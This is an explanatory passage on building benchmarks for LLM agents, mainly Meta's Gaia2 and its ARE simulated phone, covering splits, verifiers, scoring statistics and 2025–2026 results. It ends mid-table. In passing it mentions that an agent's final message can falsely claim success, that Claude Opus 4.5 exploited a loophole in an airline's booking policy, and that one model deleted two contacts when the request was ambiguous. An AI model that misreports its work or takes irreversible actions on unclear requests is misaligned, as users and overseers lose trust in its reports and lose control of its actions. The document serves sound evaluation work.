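# Designing a benchmark for general LLM agents: capability splits, verifiable scenarios and the limits of final-answer grading

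## What an agent benchmark contains

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks, with a procedure for grading each attempt, for measuring how well AI systems carry out work on a user's behalf. Older tests of large language models (LLMs), the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, grade the text a model writes in answer to a question. An agent benchmark also has to grade what the system does, because its final message to the user may be untrue. In Gaia2, a benchmark Meta released in September 2025, the system operates a simulated smartphone and may take up to 200 steps, such as reading emails, ordering cabs and editing a calendar, before it writes that message.

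### What an agent does in one run

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. A tool is a function with a name and arguments, such as one that searches an inbox or sends an email. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into a tool call, returns the result to the model and controls when the run ends. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) runs every model in a common type of scaffold called ReAct, in which the model writes a short thought and one tool call at each step and then receives the result. A different scaffold can change the score, so a result always describes a model and a scaffold together. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes this point in its definition of an agent.

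The tools operate on an environment, which consists of the apps, data and rules the agent works with. It is usually simulated. The state is everything in the environment at one moment, such as all emails, calendar entries and orders. A read action is a tool call that only retrieves information from the state, while a write action changes it.

One example task from Froger and colleagues asks the agent to add a year to the age of every contact who is 24 or younger. A sensible agent first lists the contacts and checks their ages. These are read actions, which change nothing, so the agent can make as many as it likes. It then edits each matching entry, with one write action per person, and tells the user in a message that it has finished. The record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results in one run is called the trace, or "trajectory" in many papers.

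### What the designer has to decide

Designers first choose which abilities to test. A single overall score is little help to a developer whose agent finds facts well but misses deadlines, so some benchmarks divide their tasks into capability splits. Each split is a group of tasks chosen to stress one ability, and it is scored separately.

Benchmark designers then have to write tasks whose correct outcome they know in advance. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, count the task description, the tools and the starting state of the environment as parts of an agent's input, and a gap in any of them can spoil the test. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look for it in one particular place, an agent can write a correct script and still fail.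 A complete test item, usually called a scenario, includes a starting state, a user request, any scheduled events and a way to decide success.

The remaining choice is how to grade. A verifier is the procedure that determines whether a run passes or fails. It may be ordinary code, or it may include an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer, an argument of a tool call or a whole trace is acceptable. A run leaves three kinds of evidence for the verifier: the final answer, the trace and the state. Anthropic illustrates the gap between the final answer and the state with an agent that ends its run by saying, "Your flight has been booked." Final-answer grading judges a run only by the last thing the agent says, which here is that sentence. The trace would show whether the agent called the booking tool and what the tool returned. The airline's database, which is part of the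 state, would show whether a reservation exists.

The final answer is still useful. If the customer had only wanted to know which flight was cheapest, the answer would be all the agent had to produce, and the database would be unchanged. Grading only the final answer becomes a problem when the user wants the agent to take an action.

State-based verification grades a run by what the agent changed, using one of two methods. Final-state comparison checks only the state at the end of the run. Write-action matching checks each change, usually against oracle actions, the write actions that the scenario's authors recorded as the correct solution. An agent that puts a meeting on the wrong day and then corrects the entry can pass under final-state comparison and fail under write-action matching.

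Verifiers make mistakes in both directions. A false pass accepts a wrong run and a false fail rejects a right one. Anthropic describes what looks like a false fail on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service: its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution, and the benchmark marked the run as failed. (An airline might well side with the benchmark.)

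A language model's results vary from run to run, so researchers repeat each scenario and commonly report pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, averaged over all scenarios and runs. An agent that solves a scenario in two out of three runs earns two thirds of a point for it.

### From GAIA to Gaia2

Gaia2 grew out of *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that grades only final answers. *GAIA* contains 466 questions that are simple but tedious for people and were very hard for AI systems of the time. One example is to find the enrolment count of a particular clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website, where the answer is 90. Harder questions require a chain of many such look-ups. Each question has one short correct answer, and a script compares the agent's answer with it after standardising the format. Human annotators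 scored 92%, while GPT-4 scored 15% with plugins that the researchers picked by hand for each question.

Mialon and colleagues acknowledged limits in this design. A web page could change or vanish after a question was written but before an agent was tested on it. The agents never had to do more than click, because posting comments or booking meetings on real websites would have amounted to spam. The researchers did not grade the trace, since many different paths lead to the same answer and they saw no simple way to mark them.

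Two years later, GAIA's easiest levels had become too easy and models were close to solving the hardest, according to Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025), the release post for its successor, Gaia2. In an interview, Arize's *Meta AI Researcher Explains ARE and Gaia2*, Grégoire Mialon called the original "narrow and getting saturated". Meta presented Gaia2 in two papers. *ARE* (Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues, September 2025) introduced the benchmark together with the simulation platform. A separate Gaia2 paper followed in February 2026, and Froger and colleagues gave a talk on it that April at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

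Andrews and colleagues do not use the live web in the new benchmark because it changes constantly, which makes results hard to reproduce, and because it is a poor place to study write actions. On a simulated phone, an agent can send mistaken emails that nobody receives, and the researchers can then restore the phone exactly as it was.

Gaia2's use of a simulated phone instead of the open web exposes it to an objection that Mialon and colleagues raised in 2023, when they presented GAIA's use of the open web as an advantage. They argued that closed environments risk measuring how well an assistant has learned a particular set of software interfaces. Andrews and colleagues accept that a simulation is only as good as the effort spent on its variety and realism. One group of Gaia2 scenarios tests part of this concern by altering the tools' descriptions and call formats, but it cannot show that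 success on a simulated phone carries over to a real one.

Two benchmarks from 2024, AppWorld and ToolSandbox, already had simulated apps. Andrews and colleagues saw the larger gap in how earlier benchmarks treated time. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and in SWE-bench, where agents repair bugs in real software projects, the environment does not change on its own while the agent works, so nobody replies late, cancels or interrupts.

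### The ARE platform

Meta Agents Research Environments (ARE) is the software that runs Gaia2. Its basic unit is the app, which holds its own data and offers tools for working with it. The app's programmer labels every tool as read or write. Some tools are available only to the user or the simulation, such as the one that delivers a message from a friend. The agent also talks to the user through an app, so each message it sends to the user is a tool call and counts as a write action. ARE can therefore handle GAIA-style questions without special treatment, because the one correct write action is a message that contains the answer.

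In ARE, everything that happens is an event, including a tool call by the agent, a request from the user or an email due to arrive one minute after the start. ARE timestamps and logs each event. Some events are conditional, such as a cab cancellation that occurs only if the agent has booked a cab. Others are checks that can end a run early if the agent has not reached a milestone by a deadline.

An event graph specifies which events and oracle actions must happen before others. It is a directed acyclic graph, meaning its arrows never form a loop. An event with two arrows leading into it happens only after both of its predecessors. Two events with no path between them can happen in either order, so an agent that must email two people can usually email either one first.

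The agent does not automatically learn of every event. Notifications, short notices that the scaffold inserts into the model's context at the start of a step, tell it about some of them, and the researcher sets how many:

| Level | What the agent hears about without looking |
|---|---|
| Low | Messages from the user only |
| Medium (the default in Gaia2) | Also new emails and chat messages, calendar changes by other people, order updates, and rides that end or fall through |
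| High | Also events unconnected with the agent's work, such as a new product in the shop or a new flat to rent |

An agent can always check for updates itself. At the low notification level, an email still arrives in the inbox, and an agent that opens the inbox will find it.

The most unusual part is the clock, which runs during each turn and stops between turns. A turn starts when the agent receives a user's message or notice of an event, and it ends when the agent reports back to the user. Simulated time passes while the model is thinking, so if it thinks for two minutes, two more minutes of events take place on the phone. In the benchmark runs, ARE implements this by freezing the phone during each call to the model and then moving the clock forward by the time the model took to respond. Repeated server errors therefore do not count against the agent. The agent can also call a tool that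 waits, in which case the simulation skips from one event to the next and simulated hours pass in a few real minutes.

Froger and colleagues run every scenario three times. The environment behaves identically given the same starting state and random seed, but the model's behavior varies between runs.

### The simulated phone

Gaia2's simulated phone has 12 apps, including Emails, Chats, Calendar, Contacts, Shopping and Cabs, with a total of 101 tools. It has 10 versions, called "universes", and each holds the data of a different invented person, such as a retired French physics professor or a Chinese professional athlete. Meta's *Scenarios* documentation page distinguishes the universe, which is a fixed starting state, from the scenario, which unfolds from that state over time.

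A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote most of the contents from a short description of a person. It produced the contacts first so that emails and calendar entries would mention people in the contact list. Andrews and colleagues put the average universe, excluding stored files, at about 400,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) of raw text, or about 800,000 with the data structure around it. They required the tested models to accept at least 128,000 tokens at once. A model near that minimum cannot take in a whole universe, so it has to find what it needs through read actions. The contents may also be inconsistent. Message times may not fit the calendar, and a photo mentioned in a chat may not exist among the files.

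Human annotators wrote 800 core scenarios for these phones. Another 320 come from reusing 160 of them twice, once with faults and distractions and once with the apps replaced by other agents.

### One scenario from start to finish

Andrews and colleagues show how a scenario runs with a two-turn example. The user begins, "Can you ask my mom to send me our family streaming password?" This message is the first event and activates the agent. The agent looks through the existing messages (read actions), then asks the mother for the password in the Chats app (a write action). It tells the user that it has sent the request, which ends the turn. The clock stops, and the verifier checks what the agent has done so far. If the agent had written to the wrong person, the run would fail and end here.

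In the second turn, the user asks the agent to send the password to the father as soon as it arrives. The agent returns to Chats, where it made the request, and looks for a reply. Meanwhile, the mother replies by email, as a scheduled event. When the agent receives a notification, it stops searching Chats, opens the email, sends the password to the father and reports success to the user. The verifier then checks the log of the whole interaction.

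A grader that sees only the agent's closing message can't tell whether the agent sent the father the password or merely claimed to. It would have to check the messages on the phone. At the medium notification level, the agent is notified when the mother's email arrives. At the low level it isn't, and an agent that watches only Chats will wait for a reply that never appears there.

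## Dividing agent ability into separate test sets

Gaia2 gives each model seven scores, one per split, and an overall score that averages them. Models with the same overall score can differ widely on individual splits. In the 2025 results that Froger and colleagues published, xAI's Grok-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking both scored 15.7% overall. Grok-4 passed 57.5% of its attempts at Search scenarios, which require the agent to find information, but only 8.8% at Execution scenarios, which require it to make a series of changes. Qwen3 passed 36.2% and 28.1%, respectively. On these figures, Grok-4 would be the better choice for a research assistant, and Qwen3 for an assistant that edits calendars.

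### The five core splits

Annotators wrote 800 scenarios for Gaia2, divided into five core splits of 160 each. *ARE* describes the abilities these splits test as necessary, but not sufficient, for a general-purpose agent. The researchers asked annotators to make each scenario difficult in only one respect, so that a low score would indicate a particular weakness.

Execution scenarios require several write actions, sometimes in a fixed order. One example is adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger. The verifier requires exactly the write actions in the recorded solution, so one missed contact or one extra edit fails the whole run. Longer tasks are therefore harder to pass. An agent that gets each edit right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would complete ten edits without a mistake in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

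Search scenarios require several read actions and one write action, the message that gives the user the answer. In one scenario the user asks, "Which city do most of my friends live in?" A friend here means any contact the user has chatted with one-to-one at least once in the Chats app, and if there is a tie the user wants the city that comes first alphabetically. The agent has to list the conversations, discard the group chats, look up each remaining person's city in Contacts, count the cities and check for a tie. It can perform the read actions in any order, as long as it sends the answer before the scenario times out. Under the annotation guidelines, answers should be short, easy to check and need no complex calculation. Of all the splits, Search is closest to the original GAIA, except that the agent searches the contents of a phone instead of the web.

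The other three core splits need a more even mix of reading and writing, and each adds a difficulty:

- **Ambiguity:** the request is impossible, contradictory or open to several readings, and the agent should report this instead of guessing.
- **Adaptability:** the agent's own actions have consequences, such as a friend's reply proposing another time, and it has to revise its plan.
- **Time:** the agent has to act at a set moment or before a deadline.

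The table gives pass@1 scores, in percent, for some of the models that Froger and colleagues tested in September 2025. The word after GPT-5 is the name of the setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Agent2Agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 | 42.1 |
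| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 37.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 24.6 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Grok-4 | 8.8 | 57.5 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 28.1 | 36.2 | 10.0 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 12.5 | 15.7 |

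### Overlap between the splits

Froger and colleagues call the core splits dominant "flavors" and don't claim they are independent, because almost any natural task combines several abilities. They tried writing scenarios that deliberately combined three or more abilities, but the tasks were unnatural and gave no clear signal, so Gaia2 has no combined split. They think the ordinary scenarios already combine abilities in realistic ways and still let developers trace a failure to its cause.

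The scores support the first half of that view. If every split measured the same general ability, a change that improved the agent should raise every score. Moving GPT-5 from minimal to high reasoning adds 53 points on Search and 37 on Execution, but it lowers the Time score from 5.2% to zero, a drop that a single score for agent ability would hide. The Agent2Agent score rises at the low setting and falls again at the high one.

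A low Time score does not by itself show why an agent failed, because Time scenarios also require other abilities. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to message each colleague they are meeting today to find out who is ordering the cab, and to order one if nobody replies within three minutes. The agent has to find the right colleagues, write to each separately, wait, check for replies and place the order. If it overlooks one colleague, it fails the scenario even if it makes no mistake about time.

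Grok-4 scored 8.8% on Execution. *ARE* links the model's uneven scores to specialisation in search, but also reports that xAI's service frequently returned empty responses, which made the results vary widely. Some of the Execution failures may therefore have little to do with the model's ability to edit contacts.

An agent that does well on Search and Execution but badly on Time probably has a problem with timing. This comparison is not conclusive, because each core split contains different scenarios. Running the same scenarios twice and changing one thing gives stronger evidence. When Froger and colleagues replaced each model's real response time with a short fixed delay, GPT-5 (high) rose from 0% to 34.4% on Time, so slow responses explain that part of its failures.

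Another method is to record which of the verifier's checks each failed run fails first. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) did this after translating four of the core splits into ten languages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 failed 17.0 percentage points more often in the other languages than in English. Runs with the wrong number of tool calls accounted for 10.6 of those points, and runs with an unacceptable written reply for 6.2. Failures on numbers and categories hardly changed. Split scores alone would have shown a decline in every split but not its cause.

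### Noise and Agent2Agent

Noise and Agent2Agent both use the same 160 core scenarios, a sample called Gaia2-mini, and change the environment without changing the correct outcome. A developer can run the same scenarios with and without the change, which makes Noise and Agent2Agent closer to a controlled experiment than the core splits are.

The Noise test set makes the phone unreliable. Tools have altered descriptions and call formats, each tool call fails with a probability of 0.1, and ten irrelevant events occur every minute, such as incoming emails or new products in the shop. An agent that makes 20 calls has an 88% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). When a call fails, the agent has to notice the error and try again.

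Froger and colleagues ran Claude 4 Sonnet on 160 scenarios at each of four noise levels. It scored 31.2% with no noise, 35.0% with low noise, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% with high noise. The gain at low noise is only six scenarios and could easily be chance, but the drop at high noise is far too large for that. The effect of the default level is less certain, because the main results give the same model 27.7% at that level, about four points higher.

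The right baseline for the Noise split is a run of the same scenarios without noise. Claude 4 Sonnet scores 31.2% on that run and 27.7% with noise, a loss of 3.5 points. Comparing its Noise score with its 37.6% average across the five core splits would overstate the loss as about ten points. Even the matched comparison cannot show which disturbance caused the drop, because failed calls, altered tools and distracting events occur together.

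In Agent2Agent, the main agent loses direct access to the apps. A separate agent runs each app, and the main agent has to send it written instructions and work from its reports. By default the same model fills every role, so the score combines skill at giving instructions with skill at carrying them out. Froger and colleagues separated the two by pairing Claude 4 Sonnet with a weaker model, Llama 4 Maverick:

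| | Llama 4 Maverick as main agent | Claude 4 Sonnet as main agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 4 Maverick runs the apps** | 8.5% | 16.2% |
| **Claude 4 Sonnet runs the apps** | 18.3% | 29.3% |

Putting the stronger model in charge of the apps adds 9.8 points when Llama is the main agent and 13.1 when Claude is. Making the stronger model the main agent adds 7.7 or 11.0 points, depending on which model runs the apps. Both roles matter, and running the apps may matter slightly more. (The paper's prose swaps the two mixed pairings, so a reader who relies on it would conclude the opposite.)

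Working through other agents can help some models. As Froger and colleagues replaced more of the apps with agents, Llama 4 Maverick made fewer tool errors and gained more from repeated attempts. Claude 4 Sonnet showed no such gain for the tokens it used. They suggest that Claude's training may already have suited it to working alone, in which case delegation mostly adds overhead.

### How other benchmarks divide their tasks

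ToolSandbox, one of the earlier benchmarks with simulated apps, labels its scenarios by structure. The labels show whether a task needs one tool call or several, whether one tool works only after another has changed a setting (as when the agent must send a text while mobile service is off), whether the agent has to convert everyday wording into a form that a tool accepts, and whether necessary information is missing. A scenario can have several labels, whereas Gaia2 assigns each core scenario to a single split.

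The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models call tools correctly, groups many of its tasks by the form of the call. Some need a single call, others several calls at once, and others a conversation over several turns. In some conversations, the designers withhold a tool or a detail that the model needs. The third version, from 2024, also described a composite group that combined several of these difficulties. Gaia2's designers tried this kind of split and dropped it.

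τ²-bench divides its customer-service tasks by industry into airline, retail and telecom. An airline can see directly how an agent handles airline work, but the score does not show which ability let the agent down. The designers addressed this with a controlled change. They also ran telecom tasks without the simulated customer, giving the agent all the tools, to separate errors of reasoning from errors of communication.

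*ARE* acknowledges that Gaia2 does not explicitly test memory, decisions over long periods, or an agent's ability to improve itself. It suggests testing memory on the same phones by letting an agent study the contents in advance, then forbidding read actions during the scenario, so that the agent has to fill in every write action from memory. The platform can run scenarios that last for days of simulated time, although Gaia2's Time scenarios last no more than five minutes.

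### From split scores to an overall score

The overall score is the plain mean of the seven split scores. For GPT-5 (high):

(69.2 + 79.6 + 51.9 + 40.4 + 0.0 + 35.4 + 17.9) / 7 = 42.1

Weighting the splits equally favours some scenarios over others. Noise and Agent2Agent both reuse Gaia2-mini, so each of its 160 scenarios counts three times towards the total, while the other 640 count once. Averaging only the five core splits would raise GPT-5 (high) to 48.2%. It would also reverse the order of two models that are effectively tied. Claude 4 Sonnet leads GPT-5 (low) by 34.8% to 34.6% overall, but trails it by 37.6% to 37.8% on the core splits.

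### How precise the scores are

Froger and colleagues report GPT-5 (high)'s Execution score as 69.2 ± 2.1. The second number is a standard error, which estimates how much a score would typically vary if the researchers repeated the measurement. It matches the usual formula for a proportion, where *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of attempts:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 160 scenarios and three runs of each, *n* is 480, and √(0.692 × 0.308 / 480) is 0.021, or 2.1 points.

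This calculation treats the 480 attempts as independent, as if each one used a new scenario. In practice, an agent that fails a scenario once is more likely to fail it again, so the second and third runs add less information than new scenarios would. If the three runs always agreed, the real sample would be 160, and the standard error would be about 3.7 points. Between these extremes, the error depends on ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario:

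SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 480 × (1 + 2ρ))

A correlation of 0.5, for instance, gives about 3.0 points.

Most users of a benchmark want to predict how an agent would do on new scenarios of the same kind, so they need the larger error figures. A reader who cares only about these 160 scenarios can ignore the variation that comes from which scenarios the annotators happened to write, and for that purpose ±2.1 is, if anything, too wide.

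The difference can change a conclusion. GPT-5 (high) leads Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking on Execution by 7.1 points. The standard error of a gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The published errors give 3.0 points and a 95% confidence interval for the lead of about 1 to 13 points, which excludes zero, so the lead looks real. With 160 as the sample size, the standard error is 5.3 points and the interval runs from about −3 to 17.5, so the models might be equally good at this kind of task.

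Comparing the models scenario by scenario can recover some of the lost precision. Both attempted the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. That shared difficulty cancels out when a researcher takes the difference on each scenario before averaging. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap would fall from 5.3 to about 3.7 points, which would make a 7.1-point lead borderline. (The 0.5 is an illustration, not a measured value.)

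Caciolai and colleagues use methods of this kind. They compare English with each of the other languages on matched scenarios, and for several estimates they resample whole scenarios to keep repeated runs of a scenario together. Others could apply such methods to the 2025 results because, according to Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, the traces behind its scores are public.

Grok-4's published errors, ±2.2 on Execution and ±3.9 on Search, match the formula's values for 160 attempts, not 480. All seven of its scores also correspond to whole numbers of scenarios out of 160. Its scores probably come from one run, although the leaderboard lists three.

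### Consistency and cost

Pass@1 does not measure consistency. An agent with an even chance of passing each scenario scores 50%, and so does an agent that always passes half the scenarios and always fails the rest. To measure consistency, τ-bench introduced pass^k, the chance that *k* attempts at the same scenario all succeed, averaged over scenarios. With *k* = 3, the first agent scores 12.5% and the second 50%. The similarly named pass@k counts a scenario as solved if *any* of *k* attempts succeeds, which gives 87.5% and 50%. Caciolai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 scores 9.1 points lower in other languages than in English when one success in three attempts is enough, but 17.5 points lower when all three must succeed, so it can often do the translated tasks, but much less reliably.

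The split scores also leave out cost. *ARE* recommends measures such as success rate per dollar. In 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet cost roughly three times as much as GPT-5 (low) for almost the same overall score, so GPT-5 (low) solved about three times as many scenarios per dollar. That ratio ignores speed, and GPT-5 (low) was much slower. Success per dollar can also overrate a cheap agent that often fails, because the price of a run excludes the harm from mistakes such as emailing the wrong person. *ARE* also reports how many scenarios each model solved below a given cost per scenario. For every model, raising that limit beyond some point added few successes.

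### Results from 2026

The 2025 scores are now well out of date. The newest results by split come from Caciolai and colleagues (August 2026) and from *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, October 2026). The table shows some of their English-language scores, in percent. A dash means the study did not report that split.

| Model | Date and measure | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time |
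|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | August, pass@3 | 88.1 | 95.6 | 71.6 | 75.6 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | August, pass@3 | 81.2 | 92.4 | 41.4 | 58.8 | – |
| Kimi 2.6 | August, pass@3 | 73.8 | 94.3 | 42.8 | 55.0 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | August, pass@3 | 66.2 | 86.9 | 44.4 | 51.2 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | October, success rate | 50.0 | 84.4 | – | 28.1 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | October, success rate | 37.5 | 75.0 | – | 37.5 | 28.1 |

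The strongest of these models score near the maximum on Search. *ARE* reports that annotators were already struggling in 2025 to write Search questions that were hard enough. Scores on Ambiguity still differ widely, with a 30-point gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Caciolai and colleagues left Time, Noise and Agent2Agent for later work because the best models were furthest from saturating those three, even in English.

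The August scores can't be compared directly with the 2025 table to measure progress. They use pass@3, which gives an agent three chances and so can only equal or exceed pass@1 on the same runs. Even so, GPT-5.4 scores 41.4% on Ambiguity, below the 51.9% that GPT-5 (high) achieved on single attempts in 2025. The newer model may be worse at spotting ambiguity, but the drop could also reflect changes in the set-up, because Caciolai and colleagues used each provider's default reasoning setting and a different scaffold, OpenClaw.

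Scores can depend heavily on the scaffold. Kimi 2.6 scored close to zero in OpenClaw because the scaffold dropped some of the model's reasoning and tool calls. The researchers moved it to another scaffold, OpenCode, where it averaged 66.5% across the four splits. Feng and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash in eight systems, where it averaged between 18.8% and 55.5% on their four splits, compared with 44.5% in a ReAct scaffold. The best system was their own design, in which agents working on parts of a task can ask a coordinating agent to change their instructions or tools midway. It also cost 36% less per task than ReAct. However, the coordinating agent was Gemini 3 Flash, so the gain can't be credited to DeepSeek's model alone.

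Feng and colleagues' figures are also less precise than the earlier ones. Almost all their split scores are multiples of 1/32, which fits a sample of 32 scenarios per split. At that size, a score near 50% has a standard error of almost nine percentage points, and the difference between 28.1% and 25.0% on the Time split is one scenario.

Studies also use different judges, though this may matter less. When Caciolai and colleagues replaced Gaia2's original judge model and reworded its prompts, the verdict changed on only 3 of 462 English traces. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (November 2026), which trains agents on Gaia2, uses a much smaller judge, Qwen3.5-9B, and its agents use the model's built-in tool calling instead of a text-based ReAct loop.

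Meta's leaderboard could offer a more consistent comparison because Meta asks everyone to run the same default agent. As of June 2026, however, Meta had submitted all 16 entries itself, and the newest was from 30 September 2025.

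## Testing for ambiguity and for changed circumstances

Gaia2's verifier compares an agent's write actions with one recorded solution. This is hard when a request has several reasonable readings, as in the Ambiguity split, or when the right action depends on a reply that has not arrived yet, as in the Adaptability split. Gaia2 makes both splits gradable by restricting what their scenarios can contain, which limits what can be concluded from the scores.

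### Unclear and impossible requests

Froger and colleagues accept two kinds of Ambiguity scenario. Some tasks are impossible or contradictory, such as when the user orders a cab without giving a pickup location or asks for an item that is out of stock. Others have several valid answers and an ambiguity that is either obvious or risky to ignore.

In one example, the user asks for an hour of yoga at 6 pm every day from 16 to 21 October 2024, and adds, "Ask me in case there are conflicts." Suppose the calendar already has a dinner at 6 pm on the 18th. Under the annotation guidelines, an agent should complete the steps that are clear and then tell the user about the problem. Here it would add five yoga events and message the user about the 18th. The verifier can match these six write actions as it would in any other scenario.

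An agent fails if it books all six days. It also fails if it notices the clash and asks about it before booking anything, although a careful human assistant might do the same.

The scenario ends with the agent's message, and the user never replies. Annotators therefore don't have to write an answer that fits whatever question the agent asks, but the split can't show whether the agent would have used the answer well.

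### Asking because the user said to

The guidelines also require the user's prompt to tell the agent clearly to report ambiguities. People differ in how often they want to be consulted: one user would want the yoga session in the calendar regardless of the dinner, while another would want to choose. Without the instruction, neither behaviour would be plainly wrong. (The paper's overview of the splits leaves out the sentence about conflicts, which makes the yoga task look like a test of the agent's own judgement.)

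With this instruction, the agent has to find the clash but doesn't have to decide whether it is worth interrupting the user, which is much of what makes clarification difficult in ordinary use. A high score therefore shows that an agent can detect problems when told to look for them, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent behaves when a user gives no such instruction.

Every Ambiguity scenario also contains a real problem, so the split never tests whether an agent can stay quiet when nothing is wrong. This matters because prompting alone can lead models either to ask for clarification on every query or to ask questions too vague to recover the missing information (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026, *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*). A stock request for clarification would not pass in Gaia2, because the agent also has to do the clear steps and identify the right problem. But the split does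 not penalize an agent for looking for problems everywhere. A useful control would be the same yoga request with six free evenings, where the agent should add six events without objecting.

### Why runs fail on Ambiguity

Even with the instruction, most models did badly in 2025. Froger and colleagues report that models tend to carry out the first approach that looks valid. But an agent can fail a run without having missed the ambiguity. When Caciolai and colleagues checked their verifier on 95 Ambiguity traces in English, it rejected 76. The first check to fail was a fixed rule, such as the number of calls to a tool, in 72 of those, and the LLM judge's opinion of the text in only four. An agent will break such a rule if it proceeds when it should ask, but also if it asks correctly and makes a redundant change.

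In one scenario, the agent must save some condos and email the contacts who wrote "Dobry den" in August. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the ambiguity and asked for clarification in all five languages examined. Several runs still failed because the agent made six save actions instead of the one in the recorded solution.

In another scenario, the user says, "Delete my contact from the US", but the phone has two American contacts. In English, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed in all three runs that the singular "contact" didn't match the phone, and it asked the user instead of deleting anyone. In Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian, where the translated phrase does not mark the singular, it deleted both contacts every time. Caciolai and colleagues attribute the deletions to the translation, since the new wording no longer contradicts what is on the phone. Averaged over ten languages, translation lowered the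 model's pass@3 by 11.9 points on Ambiguity but only 2.6 on Adaptability.

### Making an agent revise its plan

In one Adaptability scenario, the user wants to view a property with a friend, Kaida Schönberger. If Kaida suggests another property or time, the agent should switch to the listing she wants and reschedule. Every scenario in the split follows the same four steps:

1. The user gives the task.
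2. The agent makes the initial arrangements and sends the user a message to say so.
3. An event follows from what the agent did, such as Kaida's reply.
4. The agent revises the arrangements.

The event graph places Kaida's reply after the agent's message to the user. If she could reply earlier, a fast agent might already have entered the viewing in the calendar and would have to change it, while a slow agent could just enter the new time. The correct write actions would depend on the agent's speed. The fixed order avoids this, but it also means the agent never has to deal with a change halfway through its initial work.

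The user's prompt has to tell the agent to report after the initial arrangements. It also has to explain what the agent may do if circumstances change, without listing the steps. The agent therefore has some warning, as in Ambiguity, that Kaida may propose something else. It still has to notice her reply, interpret it and make the right edits. The split does not test how an agent copes with a change the user never anticipated, such as the landlord withdrawing the flat.

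Annotators make the scenarios harder by adding distractor events, which resemble the relevant event and are meant to mislead the agent. In the flat-viewing scenario, a distractor could be a message from another friend proposing a different flat. An agent that acts on this message makes an extra write action and fails. Annotators design each distractor for a particular scenario, whereas the events in the Noise split are random.

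The verifier can pass an agent that changes its plan for a friend but fail one that corrects its own mistake. In an Adaptability scenario about a guest list, Caciolai and colleagues found runs in which the agent left something out, noticed, and redid the work correctly. Those runs failed because the verifier counted the abandoned attempt as an extra action.

### When the first turn hides the second

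As in the streaming-password example, ARE starts a new turn only if the agent passed the previous one. Annotators write later events assuming the earlier steps succeeded, and Kaida can't sensibly reply to a message the agent never sent. Stopping early also avoids spending compute on a run that has already failed.

As a result, an agent that slips while making the initial arrangements never receives the reply it was supposed to adapt to. For a scenario with one change, the pass rate is a product:

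P(pass) = P(initial turn passes) × P(revision passes, given that the initial turn passed)

Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking scored 42.1% on Adaptability, but this score doesn't show how well it revises plans, because a run can also fail in the initial turn. If it completed the initial turn in 90% of runs, it revised its plans correctly in about 47% of those. If it completed the initial turn in only 62.1% of runs, which was its pass rate on Execution scenarios, it revised correctly in about 68% of them. Reporting a separate pass rate for each turn would distinguish these cases, as would starting every agent's second turn from the correct state to test revision alone.

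In Gaia2's hidden test set, by contrast, the oracle actions aren't available while the agent runs, so the verifier can't check one turn before the next begins. The next turn starts whenever the agent messages the user, whatever it has done so far. More agents therefore reach the change, including some that have already failed.

### Scores on the two splits

GPT-5's Ambiguity score rose from 20.6% with minimal reasoning to 39.6% and then 51.9% with more reasoning, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 24.2%. Some of GPT-5's gain may come from doing the clear steps more accurately, because its Execution score rose too. But Ambiguity also measures something that Execution doesn't. Kimi-K2 and GPT-5 (minimal) had similar Execution scores, 34.2% and 31.9%, but Kimi-K2 scored only 8.3% on Ambiguity, compared with 20.6% for GPT-5 (minimal).

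On Adaptability, Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking led GPT-5 (high) by less than two points. The standard error of that gap is at least three points, so the two were effectively tied.

Caciolai and colleagues report English pass@1 scores for newer models, which are more comparable to the 2025 results than the pass@3 scores are. The table pairs models from the same developers and gives scores in percent.

| Model | Year of test | Execution | Ambiguity | Adaptability |
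|---|---|---|---|---|
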